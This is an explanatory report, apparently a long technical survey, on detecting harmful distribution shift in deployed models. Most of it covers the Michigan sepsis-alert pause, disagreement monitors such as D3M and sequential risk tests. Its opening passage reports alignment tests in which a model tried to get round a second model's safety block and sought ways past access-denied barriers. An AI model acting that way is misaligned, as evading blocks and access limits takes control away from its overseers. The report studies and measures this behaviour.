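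Two purpose-built alignment tests in the same card found a difference in the same direction. In one, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an access-denied error, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Every run started just after the model had met the barrier, so these percentages don't estimate rates in ordinary use, which the simulation is meant to forecast.

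OpenAI says it introduced alignment evaluations that could block Astra models from wider internal use as coding agents.

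## The sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital switched off in 2020

Operators can count how often a deployed model raises an alert without waiting for labels. In April 2020, a surge in alerts led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The published evidence doesn't show whether the model had become less accurate or the patients had become sicker.

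### The nurses' reports and the committee's decision

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, makes the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores each patient from 0 to 100, and the score is meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6. Even if the scores are calibrated, about 94 of every 100 patients who just reach 6 will not develop sepsis within six hours, so staff have to expect many false alarms.

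When COVID-19 patients began to arrive, nurses reported that the number of alerts felt untenable. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision. Its chair, Karandeep Singh, co-authored that study and an earlier letter about the incident, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). Neither publication mentions a preset limit on alerts or a condition for turning them back on.

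### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues later counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four US health systems, including Michigan's. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily figures for some of the weeks.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
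|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% and the number of patients fell by 35% between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied more among smaller ones.

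The share gave an earlier signal than the total, although nurses have to respond to the total. In the week beginning on day 7, the share reached 11%, higher than in any earlier week, but the total was still within its usual range because the hospitals were emptying.

The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert, but this can explain only part of the rise. If none of the roughly 3,500 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, and the rest had triggered alerts as often as before, there would have been 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The actual share was 21%, so at least 410 alerts a day, or 30% of the total, must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how the model scored patients.

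### A failing model or sicker patients

Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. In the model's inputs, a patient with a fever from COVID-19 looks like one with a fever from a bacterial infection, but is less likely to have bacterial sepsis. The letter gives no accuracy figures to support this explanation.

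Four months later, Wong and colleagues were more cautious. They noted that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so the additional alerts may have been justified. They did not measure the model's accuracy either.

To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital would need to label a sample of patients from before and after the change, including some without alerts. Reviewers would decide from the patients' records who had developed sepsis. If the patients were simply sicker, there would be more high scores, but patients with a given score would develop sepsis as often as before. If the relation between symptoms and sepsis had changed, patients with the same score would develop sepsis less often.

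An invented example shows how much reviewing this takes. Suppose 15% of alerts used to precede sepsis, or 143 of the 953 daily alerts. If all 410 extra alerts were false, the proportion would fall to 10.5%. Reviewers would need about 860 alerts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level. The average hospital in the study had 57 alerts a day after the surge, so it would need about 15 days to collect the second sample. In practice it would need longer, because one patient can trigger alerts on several days and these are not independent.

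The result would also depend on the definition of sepsis. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, and reviewers who counted this as sepsis might find the model accurate, while those who counted only bacterial infections would mark the same alerts as false. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so an accurate alert could still have prompted the wrong response. Even useful alerts can overwhelm an understaffed hospital. The pause may therefore have been sensible whichever explanation is right.

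The model also had serious faults before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Those data predate COVID-19, so the pandemic cannot explain the failures, although the article partly blames it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an external validation in which the model's AUC was 0.63, not far above guessing. A hospital could have found no drop in accuracy after the surge and still had good reason to switch the model off.

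An alert rate is a crude shift estimate. It divides the scores into two bands and tracks the share in the upper one. Applying the PSI formula to these bands gives about 0.12 for the rise from 9% to 21%, just above the customary limit of 0.10 at which a bank would open an investigation. Like the PSI, the alert rate can rise because the model is responding correctly to a new population. It can also stay level while a model gets worse, if new false alerts replace true ones that the model no longer raises.

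### Fourteen checks for hospitals

In their 2021 letter, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a checklist of 14 questions about changes that might make a clinical model fail. For each question, they described what a governance committee should monitor, what clinicians should report and how the hospital might correct the problem. The supplement gives evidence for most of the checks, including the examples below.

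| Type of change | What the hospital checks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | New measuring devices, coding practices or record software | When the US adopted new diagnosis codes, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories shifted at once by more than 20% |
| Population and setting | New patient groups, clinics, treatments or diseases; changes in incidence or season | A rheumatoid arthritis model's AUC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one |
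| Behaviour | New payment incentives, patient habits, clinical routines or definitions; overreliance on the model | After changes to US payment codes, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold |

Most of these checks start from a known event, such as a software update, instead of a statistical alarm, so a hospital can examine a model before the update takes effect. For a new clinical setting, Finlayson and colleagues suggested first running the model with its outputs hidden from clinicians, so the hospital has local evidence when it decides whether to deploy. They also wanted committees to make reporting easy for clinicians and to tell them what happened to their reports. The checklist sets no numerical limits, so each committee has to judge when a change is large enough to act on.

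Experience at a Boston hospital supports two of the checks. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes how the hospital's algorithms lost accuracy after it adopted the new diagnosis codes in 2015, and again when it acquired several hospitals and added their suburban patients. But a change on the list doesn't always matter. Finlayson and colleagues gave the example of more sensitive tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. When two Toronto hospitals adopted such a test in 2015, researchers found no resulting shift in the data.

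### Alarms and retraining at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report the Toronto finding in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a neural network on data up to 2018 to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The network used 91 features, such as laboratory results and details of the admission.

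Subasri and colleagues' detector needs no labels from the new data. It passes old and new patient records through a classifier trained on the old data, then uses MMD to test whether the distribution of the classifier's outputs has changed. They chose this combination because it worked best on artificial shifts. They ran the test every day on the latest 14 days of data.

The detector found shifts between age groups, between hospital types and among patients admitted from nursing homes, but not between men and women. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, so an operator who compared only the longer periods would have missed the shift that the 14-day window showed in April 2020, during the first wave and the month Michigan paused its alert.

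The detector has the same ambiguity as a count of alerts, so Subasri and colleagues used the known outcomes to see which shifts had harmed the model's performance. The change in BNP testing lowered AUC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A move from community to academic hospitals lowered it by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but raised it by 0.07 for younger patients. The main article doesn't report how many alarms occurred without a loss of performance, which an operator would need to know before acting on an alarm.

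Subasri and colleagues then simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They replayed the data from March 2019 to August 2020 and compared this approach with retraining at fixed intervals and with never retraining. Retraining after an alarm did better than both. The best settings used a significance level of 1%, tests on 1,000 hospital stays and retraining data from the previous 60 days.

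The size of the benefit is uncertain. The article reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic (p = 0.007). AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Elsewhere, the article gives the model's AUC for the main groups of diseases as 0.75 to 0.87, so the 0.44 may be a misprint, and only the direction of the change seems reliable. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the gain, which would make the gain look larger than a hospital should expect.

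Retraining would also have come too late to help in the first weeks of a sudden change. Two weeks into a new epidemic, at least 46 of the previous 60 days of data come from before it, and many of the recent patients' two-week outcomes are still unknown. During those weeks, a hospital would still have to decide whether to keep using the old model.

Retraining can also do harm. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care data in which using models in care worsened their later performance and that of other models. This can happen, for example, when an alert prompts treatment and the patient recovers. The new training data then include a patient with dangerous symptoms as a low-risk case, and the retrained model may score the next such patient too low.

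### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

A manufacturer that retrains a medical device may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The usual way to avoid a new application for each update is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make changes that fit the plan without a further application if the device remains safe and effective.

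The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025, and its recommendations are not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to specify and validate their changes in advance and then carry them out exactly as planned. For a system like the one in Toronto, a plan would presumably have to state the alarm limit, the data used for retraining and the test a retrained model must pass before it replaces the old one.

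The FDA's main document on monitoring is still a draft, and the Federal Register (2025) notice states that it is not for implementation. In January 2025, the FDA proposed that manufacturers consider, as part of their risk assessment, how a device will maintain its performance over time. If safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital, the labelling should describe the monitoring tools and how to use them. In some applications, manufacturers would also describe their own monitoring after release, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*.

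The FDA planned to finish this guidance in fiscal 2026 only if resources permitted. On October 1, 2026, it made the guidance one of its top priorities for the next twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Those priorities also include draft guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) had requested comments on generative AI, including how to monitor it after release, in a discussion paper that imposes no requirements.

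In November 2026, the head of ECRI, a non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, said the organisation had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday hospital use. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

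### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best recent US figures come from a federally funded survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Half of the hospitals using it had developed at least one model themselves.

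Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they didn't know, which is a poor sign because the questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The figures are also weak evidence of how well hospitals monitored their models, since a hospital that checked its models once after launch could count itself among the 79%.

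Three-quarters of the hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating models, most often a dedicated AI committee (66%) or the heads of departments (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where business units, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. They report who evaluates the models but not who can switch them off. Health Data Management recommends that hospitals specify who can override a tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to use again.

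## Disagreement monitoring in hospital medicine: alarms only for harmful shift

Anyone who can suspend a hospital's model needs alarms worth acting on, but a test that responds to any change in the data raises many alarms that don't warrant action.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared such tests on two collections of small images. The researchers simulated shifts ranging from added noise to missing classes, and tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at a 5% significance level. The best method ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the probabilities the classifier assigned to each class. Averaged over all the shifts, it raised an alarm for 19% of samples of 10 images, 47% of samples of 100 and 79% of samples of 10,000.

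Some of the alarms were for harmless changes. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the new photographs showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier stayed accurate. The tests also raised an alarm on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose standard split into training and test images is supposedly random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this did not harm the classifier's performance.

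Rabanser and colleagues needed some labels to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They picked out the new images least like the old ones and checked the classifier's answers on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But a hospital that predicts deaths can't get even a few labels early, because it has to wait for the outcomes.

### Training a second model to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, proposed a test that needs no labels for the new patients. Their method, Detectron, trains a second model to match the old labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the second model mostly fails to disagree, because disagreeing would make it less accurate on the old data. If the new patients are unlike the old ones, it can disagree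 without losing that accuracy. The old data then don't determine the right answers for the new patients, which is a reason to distrust the deployed model.

Detectron weights the two aims so that contradicting the deployed model on the whole new batch counts for less than getting one more old item right. It trains up to five models in turn, each on the items where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model, and records the share of the batch on which at least one disagrees. It does the same for 100 batches of reference data and raises an alarm if the new batch's share is above the 95th percentile of the reference shares.

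The operator has to train new models for every batch, which took about two minutes in one image experiment. The operator also has to keep the training data available, so a hospital would have to store old patient records alongside the deployed model, which privacy rules may forbid.

### D3M step by step

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) avoids both requirements by sampling alternative predictions instead of training alternative models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes the method in three steps.

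First, engineers train a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability.

Next, they draw a batch of m items from reference data that they did not use for training. For each item, they sample a set of scores, convert the scores to probabilities and sample an answer. This gives one alternative set of answers for the batch, and they generate 5,000 of them. The disagreement rate of alternative k is

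d_k = (number of items where alternative k differs from the official answer) / m,

and they record the largest of the 5,000 rates, φ = max d_k. They repeat this for 1,000 reference batches to find out how high φ gets when nothing has changed.

After release, they calculate φ for each new batch of the same size. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, they raise an alarm if φ reaches the 95th percentile of the 1,000 recorded values. This step uses only the network and those values.

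Suppose each sampled answer has a 10% chance of differing from the official one, and a batch has 100 patients. The average disagreement rate is then 10%, but the highest of 5,000 such rates is typically about 22%. If the network is less sure about a new batch and the chance rises to 15%, the highest rate is about 29%.

Because D3M samples each patient's answer separately, the maximum depends mainly on how unsure the network is on average. This is a weakness when the network is confident and wrong about the new patients, because few sampled answers will differ from the official ones and φ will stay low.

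### Why disagreement can stand in for error

Suppose the rule that determines the right answers has not changed, and some model of the type under consideration reproduces it. This model does well on the old data, so it counts as a good alternative to the deployed one. If the shift is harmful, meaning that the deployed model makes more errors on the new data, the deployed model must also disagree with this alternative more often.

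Disagreement between models can cause a false alarm. Many spam filters that do equally well on English mail would disagree about French mail, even if the deployed filter happened to classify it perfectly.

The D3M paper tries to close this gap with a lemma. Let κ be the total variation distance between old and new inputs, and ε the error that the models may have on old data. According to the lemma, the deployed model's error has risen if its disagreement with a good alternative has risen by at least 2(κ + ε). But the disagreement rate between two fixed models can't change by more than κ, as the lemma's own proof assumes. The condition therefore can't be met when the inputs have shifted, and only experiments support the claim that disagreement indicates harm.

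The theoretical limit on false alarms has a similar gap. It covers only shifts under which no good alternative disagrees more than before, so it doesn't apply to cases like the French mail.

D3M is also more likely to miss harm if the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of old items may disagree on as many as 20% of them. If the maximum disagreement is already that high on old data, it may not rise on new data even when errors do. The researchers prove that the detection rate is then only of the same order as the false-alarm rate.

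### Detection rates on three harmful shifts

Both research groups used the same three datasets. The heart disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs of the same ten kinds of object as the older CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and the new images come from a different hospital. Accuracy falls in all three cases, so every alarm is correct.

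| Dataset | Batch size | Classifier test | MMD | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 15% | 9% | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| | 20 | 51% | 12% | 57% | 88% | 25% |
| | 50 | 98% | 27% | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 3% | 24% | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| | 20 | 4% | 10% | 54% | 56% | 45% |
| | 50 | 4% | 5% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 11% | 42% | 97% | 97% | 89% |
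| | 20 | 59% | 62% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| | 50 | 59% | 69% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

The entropy version of Detectron uses the entropy of the models' average probabilities instead of counting disagreements. It did better than D3M in eight of the nine settings, although the D3M paper leaves it out of its comparison.

The comparison also favours D3M because its results are for a false-alarm rate of up to 10% and include only training runs that stayed below that limit on unchanged data. The rates reported for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

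D3M's detection rate was 91% to 100% with batches of 100 and at least 99% with batches of 200. With smaller batches, the rate varied greatly between training runs. For heart disease with batches of 50, it averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so a hospital that trained the monitor once could end up with a detection rate well below the reported average.

### Two shifts in 14-day mortality

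The D3M hospital experiment included a harmless shift as well as a harmful one. The task was to predict whether a patient on a general medical ward would die within 14 days, similar to the task Subasri and colleagues used. The researchers used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, and tested batches of 200.

For the harmless shift, the model was trained on patients from before mid-2017 and tested on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Performance hardly changed, even though the period includes the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M raised few alarms at a 5% limit, and fewer than the other methods. Half-year averages could still hide a brief decline, such as one during the first wave.

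For the harmful shift, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. The death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. The model's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and all the methods detected the shift. This was an easy test, since counting patients by age would also have revealed the change.

The researchers plotted the alarm rates for both shifts but did not list the values. The evidence that D3M distinguishes harmful from harmless shifts in hospital data therefore comes mainly from one harmless shift.

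### How many alarms are real

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms are real. Suppose that 1 batch in 20 contains a harmful shift, the monitor detects 80% of these and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 batches, 50 are harmful and 40 of them trigger an alarm. The other 950 produce about 47 or 48 false alarms, so only 46% of the alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of harmful batches, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

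share of alarms that are real = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

| Harmful batches | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 1 in 20 | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 5% | 14% |

At the 10% false-alarm limit in the D3M benchmarks, fewer than a third of alarms would be real. Detecting every harmful shift would barely raise that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to four in five.

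Harmless shifts raise the false-alarm rate further, because engineers set the limit using unchanged data. Suppose a fifth of the 950 other batches contain a harmless shift and half of those trigger an alarm. The overall false-alarm rate is then 14%, and only 23% of alarms are real.

A hospital could wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If the shift lasts and the two results are independent, 93% of these double alarms would be real in the original example, but detection would fall from 80% to 64%. Harmless shifts can last too, and a second alarm would do little to rule them out. A better first response is to review some patient records. The D3M paper suggests that hospitals log the alarms for a governance committee, which could order an audit or retrain the model.

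### Difference and harm in tabular foundation models

CALD, a monitor from November 2026 by Nguyen and colleagues, shows how hard it is to avoid alarms for harmless shifts. It is designed for tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new labelled table without further training. CALD briefly adjusts the last part of such a model to fit a small labelled sample of old data and to contradict the model's original predictions on the new batch.

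These aims conflict on familiar data, so the model's loss on the labelled sample stays high, where loss measures how badly the model fits. They conflict less on unfamiliar data, so the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low compared with the losses from 50 reference batches.

The researchers tested it on fourteen shifts, using batches of 128 items and a 5% limit. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaging their published rates over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives these figures:

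| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL, a tabular foundation model, raised far fewer unwanted alarms than MMD, but its advantage over simply tracking the monitored model's highest class probability was modest. On average, CALD with TabICL still raised an alarm on 43% of harmless batches.

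Some of these alarms might be useful. On a bank marketing dataset, CALD raised an alarm almost every time for a 4.4-point drop in accuracy, which was just under the limit for harm but which an operator with a 3-point margin would want to know about. But on a dataset of hospital readmissions among diabetes patients, it raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though accuracy had risen by 2.3 points.

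The loss that CALD measures, like the distances in the spam example, responds to changes anywhere in the data, not only among the items the model gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor based only on the model's internal representation of the inputs can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. In a simulation, CALD raised no alarms when they moved the inputs slightly in a harmless direction, but it did when they moved them further in that direction.

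To close this gap, the researchers suggest adding a second signal tied to the items the model gets wrong, but they only sketch it and leave the rest to future work.

### Larger windows and later alarms

Larger batches improve detection but take longer to collect. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied this trade-off for drones that classify aerial scenes. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% when they switched to images from another collection. They ran several standard tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved with window size. One test worked well even with 16 images, but the study gives no false-alarm rates for these tests, so that test may have been more prone to alarms.

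Almansour and Tonguz also tested detectors that judge each image separately, which takes a few milliseconds at most. When set to catch 95% of the shifted images, these detectors also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

The study measured computing time but not the time needed to collect a window, which depends on how fast images arrive. The D3M results for CIFAR-10.1 allow a rough estimate of collection time. If batches are independent and each has a detection rate D, the first alarm comes after m/D items on average, where m is the batch size.

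| Batch size | Detection rate | Average items until an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 unchanged items, at 10% per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 45% | 44 | 5 |
| 50 | 74% | 68 | 2 |
| 100 | 91% | 110 | 1 |
| 200 | 99% | 202 | 0.5 |

Small batches give the earliest alarm on average, despite their low detection rate, because the monitor runs many more tests. But batches of 10 also produce twenty times as many false alarms as batches of 200. An operator should therefore compare batch sizes at the same number of false alarms per week or month, rather than the same rate per batch.

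In the mortality data, the seven hospitals had 19,041 patients in the first half of 2019, or about 15 per hospital per day. One hospital would need 13 days to fill a batch of 200. It would know all of those patients' outcomes 14 days later, so a D3M alarm would come two weeks before the hospital could count the model's errors.

### New treatments and unchanged records

Disagreement tests cannot detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a better treatment and 14-day mortality among its high-risk patients falls from 20% to 10%. If their records from the first 48 hours look the same as before, the model still predicts 20%. D3M also calculates the same disagreement rates as before, so its alarm rate stays at 5% however many batches the hospital tests.

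This is a serious limitation in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice and treatment protocols among the reasons deployed models get worse. Ginsberg and colleagues warn users not to trust such monitors blindly, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly state that CALD cannot detect concept shift.

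A new treatment may also bring new tests or diagnosis codes, which change the model's inputs and could trigger an alarm. But the strength of that alarm would depend on the new tests or codes, not on how many fewer patients die. To measure the change in mortality, the hospital has to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its patients.

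## Risk monitoring with a few labels: error rates tested continuously

A hospital that learns what happened to its patients can monitor its model's error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a shift should trigger an alarm only if it makes that rate unacceptable. Their method therefore needs labels for the new data.

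Suppose a model was wrong on 5% of its reference cases, and its operator tolerates a rise of 3 percentage points. The operator wants to check the error rate in use after every new label and get an alarm if it exceeds 8%.

### Why daily significance tests raise too many alarms

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, even if each day's test covers all the labelled cases collected so far. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, that chance is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

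Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated data to show that repeated checks raise the chance of an error. They calculated an ordinary lower bound that should exceed the true average 10% of the time. It did so at about that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But when they kept rechecking as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs with at least one such error soon passed 10%. An operator can correct for this by using a stricter level at each successive check, but simple corrections don't account for the overlap between tests and make the bounds wider than necessary.

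A confidence sequence avoids this waste. It is a series of bounds, one after each case, that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If R(t) is the average error rate over the first t cases and L(t) its lower bound, then

P(L(t) ≤ R(t) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

One way to get such a bound is to treat the test as a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is above 8%. Each wrong answer by the model multiplies the stake by 1.92, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.92. At an error rate of 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1, so the bet is fair, and at any lower rate it loses on average.

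By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the stake grows by about 2.7% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 110 cases.

To get a lower bound, the operator makes such bets against every possible error rate and takes the lowest rate not yet ruled out. This version assumes a constant error rate. When the rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another confidence sequence, which bounds the average rate so far and requires only that the cases be independent.

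### The alarm rule and the price of a small reference sample

Their rule raises an alarm when

L(t) > U + tolerance,

where U is an upper bound on the error rate in the reference data, calculated once. If U is too low with probability at most 2.5%, and L(t) is ever too high with probability at most 2.5%, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for as long as the monitor runs.

The simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)] to the observed error rate. For 2,000 reference cases and δ = 2.5%, the addition is √(3.69/4,000), or about 0.03, so a model with an observed error rate of 5% has an upper bound of 8%. With the operator's tolerance of 3 points added, an alarm requires the lower bound to exceed 11%. Uncertainty about the reference data therefore doubles the gap between the observed rate and the alarm threshold, from 3 points to 6.

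Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it doesn't account for the low variance of an error that occurs one time in twenty. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 6%, which lowers the alarm limit to 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas similarly found in simulations that harmful shifts could be detected with fewer cases by using bounds that adapt to the variance.

They also ran the rule on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised the alarm. This distortion looks like the mildest to a person, but the network did fail on those images. By contrast, they found that martingale tests of exchangeability, a kind of shift test covered under time-series forecasting, responded similarly to a harmless drift and a harmful one.

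### 430 cases before the average passes the limit

The rule tests the average error rate since release, so a long good record can conceal a new problem. Suppose the model has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 cases, which then jumps to 15%. After n more cases the average is

(50 + 0.15n) / (1,000 + n),

which passes 8% only when n reaches about 430. If N is the number of cases before the jump, the general formula is

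n = N × tolerance / (jump − tolerance),

so after 10,000 good cases the same jump would need about 4,300 more.

Even without statistical uncertainty, the average would take about 670 cases to pass the 9% limit and 1,500 to pass the 11% limit. Its lower bound would take longer. A bad period may also end before the average passes either limit. If the error rate returned to 5% after 300 cases, the average would have peaked at 7.3%, below both limits, and raising no alarm would be correct by the monitor's own definition.

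In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current error rate instead of the average. They use bets like those above, which don't require independent cases. But past results can slow this test too. With the fixed multipliers in the example, 1,000 cases at 5% error would shrink the stake so much that winning back the losses would take about 1,700 cases at 15%. The worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues derive also grows with the time before the shift.

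In their experiments, they bet nothing while the average of past errors is below the limit. This prevents the losses, but if the average covers all past cases, betting in the example doesn't begin until the same 430 cases have passed. They therefore use a sliding window, such as the latest 50 cases. The window shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely when the few cases in it are misleading. The lifetime guarantee still holds if the window determines only the size of the next bet. It is lost if the operator also discards old winnings and losses, because each window is then effectively a new test.

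Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. In the betting version, the operator only has to track one stake and reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This method is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases. At δ = 5% that guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so the operator needs a much smaller δ. For an average wait of at least 10,000 cases, the operator raises the alarm only when the stake reaches 10,000, which takes roughly 340 cases at 15% error. The delay is about the same whether the jump in error comes after 1,000 good cases or 100,000.

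Restarting seems the better choice for a model that will run for years. An occasional false alarm requires a review, but guaranteeing that there will never be one makes each later problem slower to detect.

### Prediction-powered monitoring

These tests use only labelled cases, and each label may take an expert's time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most of the cases and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. The second model can be a language model acting as a judge, much like the grader in OpenAI's deployment simulation, or even the monitored model itself.

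At each step, the operator calculates

estimate = e + η(h_U − h_L),

where e is the true error rate on the labelled cases. The other two terms are error rates as judged by the helper, h_U on the unlabelled cases and h_L on the labelled ones. The weight η sets how much the helper counts. Suppose η is 1 and the model is wrong on 7% of the labelled cases. If the helper finds errors in 10% of those cases and 12% of the unlabelled ones, the estimate is 7% + (12% − 10%) = 9%. The helper overstates the error rate, but it does so in both groups, so the bias cancels on average. The operator then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to the estimates.

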